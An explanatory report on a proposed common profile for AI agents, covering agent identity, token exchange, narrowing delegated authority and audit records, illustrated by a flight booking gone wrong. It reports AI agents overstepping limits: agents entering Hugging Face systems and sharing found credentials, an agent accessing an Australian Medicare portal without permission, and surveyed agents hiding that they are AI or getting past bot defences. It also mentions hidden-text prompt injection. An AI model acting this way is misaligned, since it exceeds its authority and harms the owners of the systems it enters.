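# Minimum interoperability requirements for AI agents: identity, data exchange, audit logs and escalation to humans

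## What a common profile for AI agents is for

An AI agent is software that chooses and carries out actions for someone without asking for approval at every step. Most agents contain a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that takes a request in ordinary words and produces the next step as text. Other software then turns that step into a search, an email or a payment. A chatbot that only suggests hotels becomes an agent when it is given access to a booking system and a payment card. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, a February 2026 notice from the US standards agency NIST, lists writing and debugging code, managing email and calendars, and shopping among the uses of agents.

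A common profile for AI agents is a document that specifies which parts of existing technical standards everyone has to use. An agent that only touches its owner's files raises few questions about standards. But when an agent acts on other people's systems, the owners of those systems have to work out whose request it is, and a common profile would give them a single way to do so.

### One request, several companies

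A traveller asks an agent for a refundable economy flight under 400 euros. The traveller's agent calls a booking agency's agent, which calls an airline's agent, and the ticket that comes back is non-refundable and in business class. This example is adapted from Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026). In their version the traveller simply wants a cheap flight, and the 400 euros is an invented figure. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* uses the case to argue for shared audit records. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the Internet's technical standards, but the IETF has not adopted it.

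The traveller is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The vendor is the company that supplies the agent software or the model inside it. The deployer is the organisation that runs the agent and is responsible for its use. If the traveller uses an assistant app, the app company is the deployer, and it may well rent its model from an outside vendor. The booking agency and the airline are also deployers, with their own vendors. The service is the system an agent acts on, here the airline's reservation system, which creates the ticket.

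The agency's agent and the airline's agent are sub-agents here because another agent called them. The label depends only on the caller, so the agency's agent would not be a sub-agent if the traveller had written to it directly.

One ticket can involve three deployers and three or more vendors, or a single vendor if all three companies rent the same model. That makes "whose AI was it?" a poor question to ask after a bad booking. The model's vendor may not know that the booking took place, and the airline may never have dealt with the traveller. A human operator is the person who receives a decision that an agent hands over, and who can approve it, refuse it or stop the agent. Roles can also overlap, since the operator for a flight might be an employee of the agency or the traveller looking at a confirmation screen.

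Several faults could have produced the wrong ticket. The traveller's agent may have left out the word "refundable" when it wrote to the agency. The agency's agent may have treated 400 euros as a preference instead of a limit, or the airline's agent may have found economy full and booked the next available option. The traveller may also have accepted an upgrade and forgotten about it. The traveller wants a refund but does not know whom to ask. All three companies keep logs, and every log may be accurate, but an entry that reads "ticket issued" does not connect the ticket to the request. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe the same problem with payments, where ordinary logs typically record that the money moved without a clear link to what the customer wanted or approved.

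### Five questions for an outsider

An outsider here is anyone who does not run the agent: the traveller, an auditor, a regulator, or another company in the chain. Outsiders need answers to five questions.

1. Which agent acted, and who runs it?
2. On whose authority did it act, and within what limits?
3. What did it do, and with what effect?
4. Is the record of all this trustworthy?
5. Which person could have intervened, and did that person do so?

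Answering one of these questions often leaves the others open. The airline can be certain that the agency's agent made the call without knowing about the 400-euro ceiling. An action also differs from its effect. The agency's agent sent a booking request, but the effect was a ticket that nobody can return, and the airline's system is the best place to record that. Whether a record can be trusted is a separate question, because the companies have money at stake. If only the agency holds the record and can edit it after the complaint arrives, the traveller has to rely on the agency's account of what happened.

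The question about people has two parts because fault depends on both whether someone could have stopped the purchase and what they did. If nobody could have stopped it, the deployer is responsible for building the system that way. If an employee saw the price and let the purchase through, the fault and the remedy look quite different.

### Two delays in 2026

A wrong ticket costs someone a few hundred euros, but the same gap appeared in two much more serious cases in the summer of 2026. The dates show roughly how large it is.

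According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, agents were inside the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, from July 11 to July 13. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, it had a log of more than 17,000 events and could describe in detail what the agents had done, but it did not know which model powered them or who ran them. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, traced the intrusion to its own agents on July 20. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs the sequence from a talk by OpenAI and writes that OpenAI found out when it contacted Hugging Face after an internal investigation.

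The other case took longer. On June 18 (June 19 in Australia), an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the later dates from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on September 10, and staff there picked up the email a day later. The government had not detected the access itself, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying the investigation would also examine why. OpenAI concedes in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it should have handled its response better.

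The Medicare delay had two parts. For up to eight weeks, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. Better OpenAI records, in a form that others could match with their own, might have shortened this period. For the next four weeks, OpenAI knew but did not tell the agency. A duty to report within a set time could prevent that kind of delay, but a record format could not.

Neither case proves that a profile would have worked. Nothing forces an agent to identify itself to a system it enters without permission, and a profile binds only the companies that follow it. A profile would more likely help the deployer, which could keep a record of every outside system its agents accessed and search it when an outsider reports a break-in.

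### What a profile is

A protocol is a set of rules for exchanging messages, covering what a message looks like, who sends first and what counts as a reply. For example, web browsers and web servers use HTTP. Someone would have to design a new protocol for accountable agents, and every company would have to build it. A profile avoids much of that work because it starts from standards that companies already use in their products.

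The idea of a profile is old. A technical report on standardised profiles by two international standards bodies (ISO/IEC, 1997) defines a profile as one or more base standards together with the options and parameter values that a particular function needs. A base standard is an approved standard that serves many uses. The aim is usually interoperability, which in the report means that systems can exchange information and use what they have exchanged. Other fields adopted the idea; ISO's *Geographic information — Profiles* (2004) applies it to map data.

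A base standard has to suit many industries, so it leaves choices open, and two products can both follow it and still fail to work together. Profiles exist to narrow those choices. For example, the standard for the JSON Web Token, a widely used format for carrying permissions, lets the issuer leave out the expiry time. A profile for agents could make it mandatory. Under ISO/IEC rules, a profile may turn an option into a requirement, attach a condition to it, put it out of scope or forbid it, but it may not contradict the base standard or relax any of its requirements. A product that conforms to the profile therefore also conforms to the base standards, but one that conforms to the base standards might not conform to the profile.

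Internet standards use capitalized words to mark how strict a requirement is. MUST allows no exceptions. SHOULD means that a company may depart from the rule if it has a good reason and has weighed the consequences, and MAY means that the rule is optional. If the rule is only that agents SHOULD pass on a price ceiling, the agency in a refund dispute could argue that it had a good reason not to.

A supplier that claims to follow a profile writes what ISO/IEC call an implementation conformance statement, a list of the capabilities and options it has built. A tester can then check the product against those requirements and no others. To test the price ceiling, for example, the tester could send the agency's agent a request with a limit of 400 euros and check whether the agent's request to the airline still includes that limit. A requirement such as "Agents must act responsibly" cannot be tested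 this way, so it does not belong in a profile.

ISO/IEC allow a profile to make binding references only to approved standards and other approved profiles, with a narrow exception for technical reports. This makes a profile for agents awkward to write now, because much of what agents need exists only as Internet-Drafts, working papers that lapse after six months unless their authors renew them. Where no approved standard covers a function, the report calls this a "gap" and gives the profile's writers three options. They can wait for the standard, narrow the profile to what existing standards cover, or state what is missing and point to a possible specification without making it binding. The third option is probably the most useful for agents. Waiting would give each vendor time to establish its own practices, and a profile limited to approved standards might offer little on chains of agents.

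ISO/IEC warn that users will fail to agree on a profile if there are too many near-identical ones, and that if there are too few, each will contain so many options that it settles very little. The five questions give a rule for keeping an agent profile small, which is to include a requirement only if an outsider could not answer one of the questions without it.

An expiry time on permissions qualifies as a requirement, because without one nobody can tell whether the agent still had authority at the moment of purchase. A rule that agents reply within two seconds does not qualify, because although customers would welcome it, it isn't needed to answer any of the questions. A full copy of the agent's reasoning is a harder case. An investigator would like to read why the agent picked business class, but can establish who acted, under what limit and with what result from other records, so the reasoning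 stays optional at most. The test for inclusion is strict because a small deployer has to build and maintain whatever each MUST requires. It also excludes a great deal, including how well an agent books flights, so an agent could meet every requirement in the profile and still do that job badly.

### Four technical tools

JSON is a way of writing data as text, in pairs of a name and a value, that people and programs can both read. The traveller's request might look like this:

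```json
{
  "cabin": "economy",
  "refundable": true,
  "max_price_eur": 400
}
```

JSON defines the syntax of a message but not the names of its fields. If the traveller's agent sends a spending limit as "max_price_eur" and the agency's software looks for "budget", the limit is lost even though both sides are using JSON correctly. One purpose of a profile is to make both sides use the same names.

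A hash is a short string that a program computes from any piece of data. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters whether the input is a sentence or a film. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. The agency could therefore hand over the hash of a conversation today and the conversation itself only if a dispute arises, and anyone could then check that the text had not changed since. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose a similar approach to keep private conversations out of shared logs. However, a hash hides short inputs badly. Someone who knows that the input is a price in whole euros can hash every likely price and compare the results.

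A digital signature depends on a pair of keys, which are two matching long numbers. The signer keeps the private key secret and gives out the public key. A program combines the data with the private key to make the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that data. If the agency signs a record that the customer asked for business class, the signature ties that claim to the agency's key but doesn't show that the claim is true.

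An access token is a piece of data that a service accepts as proof of permission. The agent gets it from an authorisation server, a system that decides who may do what, and presents it with each request. Many tokens are signed JSON. In an example by Kühlewind and Birkholz, the token names its issuer, the agent, the one calendar service that should accept it, the permission to write to that calendar, and when the permission ends. The simplest tokens can be used by anyone who holds them, including a thief who has copied one, so such a token does not by itself prove which agent is presenting it.

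## How an agent is identified and proves who it is

People use the phrase "agent identity" for five things, each of which is a different part of what an outsider wants to know. An airline that wants to know which agent bought a ticket could be looking for the language model, the software product built around it, the particular copy of that software that made the purchase, the company running that copy, or the traveller who asked for the flight.

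| Level | In the flight example | What an outsider can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model that the app company rents | Very little about who acted, since unrelated agents share the model |
| Software product | The assistant app, in a certain version | What kind of agent acted (part of question 1) |
| Running instance | The copy that handled this traveller's request | Which agent acted (question 1) and which log entries belong to it (question 3) |
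| Deployer | The app company | Who runs the agent (question 1) and whom to ask about a human operator (question 5) |
| Principal | The traveller | On whose authority the agent acted, but not within what limits (question 2) |

No name in the table settles question 4, whether the record is trustworthy.

An agent's model is a poor label even for predicting what the agent will do. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards that much of the web uses, points out in its *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) that two agents with the same model can behave in fundamentally different ways if their contexts differ. It adds that current systems have no standard way to represent these differences.

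### Software and instance

Most online services follow the OAuth standard when they issue access tokens. An application registers once and receives a client identifier, which all installed copies of a phone app normally share. This rarely caused trouble while a person logged in to each copy, because the login showed whose copy it was.

Agents are harder to tell apart. The Kantara Initiative, an industry group for digital identity, warns that agents can exist for seconds or indefinitely and that people can clone them at scale, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. If a thousand copies share one client identifier and one buys the wrong ticket, the airline cannot identify the faulty copy and would have to block all thousand to stop it.

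Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that the working groups for OAuth and workload identity examined the assumptions behind client identifiers in a joint session at IETF 127 in San Francisco in November 2026. She adds that the field has not always distinguished precisely between a piece of software and a particular instance of it. Her example is an agent that creates a sub-agent for part of a task. In her view, what the service at the other end needs to know about the sub-agent depends on the purpose, and not everyone in a transaction needs every detail.

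*Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, has the same ambiguity. Its introduction recommends a "short-lived, unique identity" for each agent, but a few pages later it recommends a "unique, persistent identity". It also recommends that each running instance have its own identity. These recommendations are compatible only if the persistent identity belongs to the agent as a product and the short-lived one belongs to a running instance.

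For a profile, it is more useful for a request to identify the agent's instance than its software version. A deployer that knows which instance acted can look up its software version and model, but it cannot use a version number to tell which of thousands of copies acted. The deployer must keep a record of each instance's version and model, because an agent can change while its name stays the same. Kantara calls this "identity drift", where the agent gains capabilities but its level of trust and authorisation does not change.

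### Borrowed passwords and shared keys

Many agents don't prove their own identity because they use a person's login. Members of the OpenID Foundation group report that private equity firms give AI assistants a partner's login to email and document systems so that the assistants can examine companies the firms might buy. Insurers use agents that decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. In both cases, the logs attribute the agent's actions to the person. If a claim is wrongly refused, an investigator cannot tell whether the adjuster or the agent refused it, so even the insurer can't answer the first of the five questions.

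These accounts come from the group's own members and do not show how common the practice is. But NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post that draws on public comments and talks with industry, describes it as common for people to give agents their credentials.

An API key causes a similar problem between programs. It is a fixed string that a program sends with each request, and the service accepts it from anyone who has it. If five agents share a key, the service treats them as one customer. The key often sits unprotected in a configuration file or a log, where a thief or another agent can copy it. In the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Biometric Update, OpenAI's agents found working Hugging Face credentials and shared access information among themselves.

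The OpenID Foundation wants API keys treated as deprecated technology. It concedes that this is not yet practical everywhere, because direct access to most language models, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, still required them in March 2026. Switching to access tokens doesn't solve the problem by itself. The group's members have seen live systems that store tokens valid for four months, which are not much better than permanent keys. The foundation recommends token lifetimes of minutes for most agent operations.

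### Workload identity, step by step

Companies that run large numbers of programs already have a better method, which they call workload identity. A workload is a running piece of software, and an agent is one more workload. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard for naming workloads, and SPIRE is software that implements it. With SPIFFE, the booking agency could identify its agent like this:

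1. The agency sets up a trust domain, which is the set of names it controls, and gives the agent an identifier inside it, such as `spiffe://agency.example/booking-agent`.
2. When the agent starts, it requests a credential from a helper program on the same machine. The helper checks with the operating system which program is calling and under which account, and compares this with rules that the agency's administrators wrote. The agent needs no password.
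3. The machine generates a pair of keys for the agent and keeps the private key.
4. The agency's issuing server signs a credential that contains the identifier, the public key and an expiry time, often an hour away or less. The helper fetches a new credential before the old one runs out.
5. When the agent connects to the airline, it signs fresh data with its private key. The airline checks the signature against the public key in the credential.

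The signature in the last step is called proof of possession. A thief who copies the credential still cannot produce the signature, because the credential contains the identifier and the public key but not the private key. SPIFFE provides this protection when the credential is a certificate used for an encrypted connection, but not when it is a token.

The IETF's Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (WIMSE) working group is closing that gap. In its design, the token contains the agent's public key, and the agent signs each request. DPoP, a published extension to OAuth, does much the same for access tokens, and NIST expects it to mitigate many cases of token theft. A profile could therefore require proof of possession now and allow for WIMSE's format later.

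It would also have to specify whether each copy of an agent needs its own identifier, because SPIFFE leaves this open. If the agency runs ten copies of its booking agent, all ten normally share one identifier, though the agency can add an instance number to tell them apart.

A valid signature does not show that the agent was doing what its principal wanted. If a hotel's web page contains hidden text that tricks the agent into booking the most expensive room, the agent signs the booking with its own key and the signature is valid. An investigator can still use the signature to find out whose agent to examine.

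### Meeting a service for the first time

The airline in this example can check the agency's credential only because it already has the public keys of the agency's issuing server. Two companies that do business every day can exchange those keys in advance. A small hotel that gets a request from an assistant app it has never heard of doesn't have the keys it needs to check the credential.

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) limited NIST's project to agents inside enterprises and left the harder case of external agents from untrusted sources for later. NIST has since decided to cover consumer uses too. In comments to NIST, summarised by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the Better Identity Coalition called for reliable ways to tell humans, authorised agents and malicious bots apart. According to the Coalition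 for Secure AI, a service can either register agents beforehand, which gives strong guarantees but takes effort, or check signed claims with every request. The coalition advises services to give unknown agents only limited access at first, such as read-only.

Web Bot Auth, an IETF effort, takes the second route for ordinary websites. It builds on RFC 9421, a published standard for signing web requests. The assistant app's company puts its public keys in a file on its website. Its agent signs parts of each request, including the name of the site it is calling, and adds a time limit and a pointer to the key file. The hotel fetches the file and checks the signature. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests this way in 2025.

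Whoever controls the domain name vouches for the agent here. The hotel can verify that the request came from a holder of that domain's keys and that nobody changed the signed parts on the way. It cannot tell whether the company is honest, and a fraudster can register a domain for a few euros. The signature also doesn't have to cover the message body, which would contain the dates and price, so a profile for bookings would have to require signing the body.

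An agent card describes the agent that receives a call. Under A2A, a protocol for messages between agents, a provider publishes this card as a JSON file with its agent's name, its address, the company behind it, the tasks it offers and the login methods it accepts. The traveller's agent can read the booking agency's card before it sends anything, but the card gives the agency no proof of who is calling. The provider vouches for its own card, including the tasks it lists, and signing the card is optional. The caller can check that the file came from the agency's domain and, if the card is signed, that nobody has altered it.

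Decentralised identifiers (DIDs) are names in a format standardised by the World Wide Web Consortium. The holder proves control of the name with a private key, and the first part of the name determines how others find the public key. A did:key name is an encoded public key. Nobody vouches for it, and anyone can create thousands in a moment. A did:web name points to a website, so the domain owner vouches for it, as with Web Bot Auth.

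*Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Singla, 2026), an individual's draft that the IETF has not adopted, proposes a variant for agents. A registry stores each agent's record, including its permissions and whether they have been revoked, and a chain of signed tokens must lead back to a person or organisation. A service could check much more this way than with a bare domain. However, the identifier does not name its registry, so a stranger with only the identifier does not know where to look it up. The service also has to trust whoever runs the registry, which may be the principal, a company or a consortium. Another individual draft, the *Agent Identity Registry* (2026), has several registrars compete to enrol agents and gives a lower trust level to agents without security hardware.

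All of these methods leave the hotel to decide whose claims to trust. The OpenID Foundation argues that current practice fails more at this decision than at token formats or encryption, because companies rely on hand-made lists and unsigned data. It suggests OpenID Federation, in which a chain of signed statements links a company's signed description to an authority the hotel already trusts, such as an industry body. The hotel could then accept an app it has never heard of, though someone would still have to set up the industry body and pay for its checks.

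Agents also need a reason to identify themselves. Flanagan notes that a service could offer a known agent a more efficient way to exchange information, but also that an agent that compares prices and buys without seeing an advertisement threatens some business models. A shop threatened in this way might use the signature to turn the agent away. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 deployed agents by Staufer and colleagues, found that most did not disclose by default that they were AI, and that some were built to get past websites' defences against bots. A profile will change little for those agents unless services start to require identification.

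### How much information to attach

An identifier is only useful if it leads to information about the agent, and proposals differ widely on how much. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues asked the public which metadata is essential, whether it should be fixed or change with the task, and whether an identity should be tied to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. They did not propose a list of essential metadata themselves.

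The Coalition for Secure AI has a long list of attributes for identifying an agent. The fixed ones include a hash of the agent's code, the model version, the tools, the skills, the knowledge bases and the configuration. The changing ones include the current task, the operating environment, the contents of memory and a risk level. The list also covers the principal and the limits of the delegation. Agents may carry all of these attributes, and a company can require some of them for its own agents. This suits a company that controls both the agent and the system it enters. The hotel could not verify the contents of an unfamiliar agent's memory, and a list of tools would help an attacker trying to misuse the agent.

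*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes attaching an ID to an instance of an AI system, such as one chat session, and making information about the instance available to the people who deal with it. These could include a user who wants to see a safety certification, an investigator who does not know whom to investigate, or someone who needs a contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. Chan and colleagues think IDs are most warranted where an AI system makes payments or contacts people. A minimal profile should include this contact, because without it an outsider cannot reach the person who could step in. A safety certificate may help the hotel decide whether to deal with the agent, but it isn't needed to answer any of the five questions.

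*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) sets out ten tenets as NIST's starting point for agent identity systems. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, under the tenets each agent has its own accountable identity, separate from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. The tenets also call for minimal, temporary and revocable access and for records that the agent cannot alter. These are properties of a whole system, so a company could satisfy them with many different sets of data fields. NIST acknowledges that today's standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet.

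### Tracking the person behind the agent

Identifiers that help investigators can also be useful to advertisers. Flanagan worries that identifiers for agents will let different services link one person's activities, as web tracking already does, and that agents will reveal more than browsing did. A visit to an airline's website shows an interest in flights, but an instruction to an agent might also show that the traveller has a medical condition, a spending limit and a job interview that their current employer doesn't know about. She writes that labelling software as an agent need not identify its user, but the information that services exchange to establish trust could.

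Part of the answer is already in use. OpenID Connect, the login standard built on OAuth, allows pairwise identifiers, which means that each service gets a different name for the same user. One way to make them is to hash the service's name together with the account number and a secret:

```text
SHA-256("airline.example" + "account-8841" + secret)
```

The hotel's version starts from "hotel.example" and is completely different, so the two companies cannot match their customers by comparing the results. The secret is needed because account numbers are short enough to guess.

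A deployer can name agent instances in the same way. It also has to give each instance a different key for each service, because a public key shown to every service would identify the agent even if its identifier changed. The deployer keeps the list that links these names. An investigator with a good reason can ask for the relevant entry, but an advertiser has no access to it.

A service also often does not need the person's name. Flanagan observes that an agent can show it has authority to do something without revealing who granted that authority. If the hotel trusts the issuer, it might accept a signed statement that the holder of a certain key may book one room for two nights.

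These replies work well against tracking by identifier but less well against what the rest of the message reveals. An airline needs the passenger's real name, and a hotel and an airline that receive the same email address or card number can use it to match their customers. Pairwise names also don't hide the medical condition or the job interview if the agent passes them on, so the agent has to send each service only what that service needs, though the deployer still sees all of it.

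Singla's protocol has a layer for reputation, which requires an agent to keep a recognisable name over time, and a lasting name makes tracking possible. A profile can largely avoid this conflict by attaching reputation to the deployer, which has many users. That does not help someone who runs an agent at home under a personal domain, because that person is the deployer. An issuer could vouch for such people under a reference number and release their names only on a lawful request. Outsiders would then depend on the issuer to answer, which seems an acceptable drawback if it lets private individuals run their own agents.

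### The fields that remain

After the test of the five questions and the privacy objection, six fields are left. For the traveller's agent they might look like this when it contacts the booking agency:

```json
{
  "issuer": "id.assistant.example",
  "deployer": "assistant.example",
  "actor_type": "agent",
  "instance": "7f3a91c2",
  "key": "hash of the agent's public key",
  "expires": "2026-12-01T10:15:00Z"
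}
```

The issuer signs the whole set, and the agency needs the issuer's name to find the key for checking the signature. The deployer's domain should lead to a working contact. The issuer and deployer will often be the same company, but a deployer can also pay another company to act as issuer.

The actor type distinguishes the agent's actions from a person's in the agency's logs. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, counts this distinction among the baseline requirements in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. The instance identifier differs for each service, and only the deployer can link it to a software version, a model and a customer. The agent can prove on every request that it holds the key, and the expiry time shows whether the credential was still valid at the time.

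The principal is left out because one instance may work for many people in a day, and the traveller's authority covers only one flight. That authority belongs in a separate credential with its own limits. The model and software version are left out because the deployer can supply them later, but this works only if the deployer is required to keep them. If the deployer deletes its list of instances after a week and the traveller complains after two, the deployer can no longer match "7f3a91c2" to a record.

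## How authority passes from a person to an agent and onward

The credential in the flight example lets the booking agency check which agent is calling and which company runs it, but not whether the traveller asked for a flight or how much the agent may spend. Similarly, a passport proves who someone is, but a post office also requires a signed note before it hands over another person's parcel. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) calls the identity check authentication and the permission check authorisation.

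People often put the limits in the agent's instructions, for example "spend no more than 400 euros". The agent may not follow this instruction, and the airline never sees it. If the agent overspends, the traveller could still be liable. South and colleagues explain that under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be responsible for acts that an outsider reasonably believed the agent had permission to perform. It is uncertain how courts will apply this to AI agents, but an airline that received the limit in a form it could check would find it harder to claim such a belief.

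### Trading one token for another

The access token that the agency's agent receives is only good at the agency, so the agent needs another one to call the airline. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a published IETF standard, define a way to trade that token for a new one:

1. The agency's agent sends an authorisation server the token it received. This is the subject token, which identifies the party the agent is acting for.
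2. The agent adds an actor token, which identifies the agent itself, and names the service it wants to call.
3. The server checks both tokens and its own rules about who may act for whom. The subject token can include a "may_act" field that names a party allowed to take over.
4. The server issues a new token for the airline.

The fields in a token are called claims. In the new token, the "sub" claim names the traveller and the "act" claim names the agency's agent. An agent that acted earlier goes into a second "act" inside the first:

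```json
{
  "sub": "traveller-52c8",
  "act": {
    "sub": "booking-agent.agency.example",
    "act": {
      "sub": "7f3a91c2.assistant.example"
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost "act" identifies the agent now presenting the token, and the innermost identifies the first agent in the chain. The OpenID Foundation warns that without this history, the last service in a four-hop chain may have a record of only the last agent, and none of the person who started the chain.

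The actor token is optional. If the agent sends only the subject token, the new token names only the traveller, so the airline cannot tell the agent from the traveller. The standard calls this impersonation. A token that names both parties expresses delegation, but the server can decide not to issue such a token even when the agent has sent both tokens. A profile for agents should therefore make the actor token and the "act" claim mandatory, so that whoever receives the new token can tell which agent acted.

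An "act" claim contains only identities, with no limits or expiry times, so the airline can tell from the nested names that the traveller's agent was involved, but not what that agent had permission to do. The standard also forbids the airline to base an access decision on earlier actors. A profile may not relax that rule, but it could put the earlier actors' limits in a separate claim at the top level of the token, where the airline may take them into account.

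### Finer limits and longer routes

OAuth traditionally expresses permission as a scope, a short label such as "book". Scopes are blunt. If an agent requests "search" and "book" for two airlines, it is asking for both permissions at both airlines. NIST writes that concern about such coarse permissions led to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension in which the agent asks for permission in structured JSON:

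```json
{
  "type": "flight_booking",
  "actions": ["search", "book"],
  "cabin": "economy",
  "refundable": true,
  "max_price_eur": 400
}
```

Whoever defines a type decides which fields belong to it. The type "flight_booking" is invented for this example, and airlines and agencies would have to agree on a real one before they could compare each other's limits.

*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), a draft from the IETF's OAuth working group, describes a different extension that helps an agent get a token from another company. Suppose an employee logs in to a travel tool through the employer's identity provider, the system that handles the company's logins. The tool exchanges proof of that login for a signed grant, called an ID-JAG, addressed to an airline's authorisation server. That server checks the grant and issues its own access token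 with the permissions the airline allows.

The employee doesn't have to click through an approval screen at the airline, and the employer can control which tools connect to which services. The grant can also include structured limits like the ones above. But this method works only if the airline already trusts that identity provider for logins, so it suits a company with a corporate travel account better than a traveller the airline has never dealt with.

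Once the airline receives a request, its agent may call fare, payment and ticketing systems. Transaction tokens carry the user's identity, the calling software's identity and the authorisation details between these systems. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) limits the tokens to a single trusted domain, so they cannot be used outside the airline. The OAuth working group has reached consensus on the draft and plans to submit it for approval in December 2026.

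*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026), an individual's draft, adapts the idea to chains of agents. A token service replaces the token whenever one agent hands over to another, but "sub" and "act" keep their original values. In ordinary token exchange, the outermost "act" changes with each new agent, so a service that reads "act" could find the current agent in one kind of token and the first agent in the other. McGuinness (2026) notes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that the existing specifications don't define a consistent way to represent actors across these token types. A common profile could close this gap fairly easily by fixing one meaning for "act".

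### The narrowing rule

Authority may shrink when one agent passes it to the next, but it may not grow. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, calls this attenuation. For a profile, the rule has to be exact enough to test. For each hop *n* and the next hop *n* + 1:

```text
actions(n+1) ⊆ actions(n)
every limit at hop n also applies at hop n+1, at least as strictly
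expiry(n+1) ≤ expiry(n)
```

The first line means that the next hop may permit only actions that were permitted before. The meaning of "at least as strictly" depends on the limit. A price ceiling must stay the same or fall. A list of allowed cabins may lose entries but not gain any. A condition such as "refundable" must remain, because a missing limit counts as no limit. A hop may also add limits.

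The rule does not cover the name of the service that should accept the token, because that name is meant to change at every hop. A traveller who wants to exclude a certain airline needs a separate field to do so.

Token exchange does not enforce the rule. In one example by Jones and colleagues, the new token expires 3,550 seconds (about 59 minutes) after the token the client exchanged for it. That exchange conforms to the standard but breaks the third line, so a profile would have to forbid it.

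### The flight at three hops

In the wrong-ticket case, suppose that each company's authorisation server issues the token its own agent presents. The tokens would then look like this:

| Content | Hop 1: traveller's agent calls agency's agent | Hop 2: agency's agent calls airline's agent | Hop 3: airline's agent calls reservation system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | traveller-52c8 | traveller-52c8 | traveller-52c8 |
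| Current actor | Traveller's agent | Agency's agent | Airline's agent |
| Earlier actors | None | Traveller's agent | Agency's agent, traveller's agent |
| Actions | Search, book | Book | Book |
| Cabin | Economy | Economy | Economy |
| Price ceiling | 400 euros | 380 euros | 380 euros |
| Refundable | Required | Missing | Missing |
| Expiry | 10:15 | 10:10 | 10:10 |
| Compared with the step before | Matches the request | Fails | Passes |

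The agency's agent made three changes the rule allows. It removed "search", lowered the ceiling to leave room for a 20-euro fee, and chose an earlier expiry. But it also dropped the "refundable" limit, which widens its authority to include tickets the traveller had ruled out. The chain fails at hop two, and the airline's agent should refuse the request before anyone issues a ticket. If the cheapest refundable seat costs 450 euros, the agency has to go back to the traveller for new authority.

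The check at hop three passes because neither of the two tokens being compared contains the limit. A reservation system that compares only those two tokens would issue the ticket. To catch the missing limit, it has to check every consecutive pair of tokens back to the traveller's own grant.

The business-class seat is a separate fault. All three tokens specify economy, so the airline sold a seat that its own token did not permit. To catch this, the service also has to compare the final booking with the last token. The rule cannot catch a mistake made before the first hop either. If the traveller's agent had left out "refundable" at the start, all three tokens would narrow correctly and the ticket would still be wrong.

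The traveller's reference is the same at every hop, which seems to conflict with giving each service a different name for the same person. Using a new reference for each booking resolves most of this conflict, because the three companies can see that they are handling the same request but cannot use the reference to recognise the traveller in a later booking.

### From a sentence to a signed limit

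South and colleagues focus on the step before the first hop, where a person puts their wishes into a token. They propose three tokens. The ID token from an ordinary login describes the user, and a second token describes the agent. The third is a delegation token, which the user signs. It refers to the other two, for instance by their hashes, and contains the limits and an expiry time. A service that trusts the login provider can then check that this person authorised this agent for this task.

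Most users will not write limits in JSON, so the proposal has a language model translate them from plain language. In the paper's example, a user writes that the agent may read and change the folders of the project projectAlpha but may not open the financial ones. The model turns this into a formal rule that blocks the folder "financials2023", and the user corrects or approves the rule. Ordinary software then enforces the rule, so the agent cannot open the folder even if someone tricks it. South and colleagues consider instructions in plain language too imprecise to be the only control.

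They extend the idea to two agents by having the second one restate the limits. A project agent asks an accounting agent for data, and the accounting agent replies that it understands the request as read-only access to two columns of one dataset. The user or the project agent then approves. In the flight case, the agency's agent might reply "economy, up to 400 euros", and someone would have to notice the missing word. A busy traveller might miss it, and so might the traveller's agent, since it probably depends on a language model that could have made the same omission.

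The paper acknowledges that reviewers overlook small errors in the translated permissions, that attackers can try to manipulate the translation, and that the user may have to rely on the company at the other end to enforce the limits. It leaves how reliably models translate permissions to later research, so the approach is plausible but unproven. Users may also have to sign in separately for every service, and the login provider can see which services their agents visit.

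### Why several companies are harder than one

Within a company, one authorisation server can issue every token and compare each request with the one before, but no single server can do this when the chain runs through an assistant app, an agency and an airline. Reece lists ten requirements for such chains in an individual draft of August 2026, which the IETF has not adopted. Reece argues that no widely deployed mechanism supports revocation and audit while also letting one company independently verify a chain of narrowing authority from another, but deliberately doesn't propose one.

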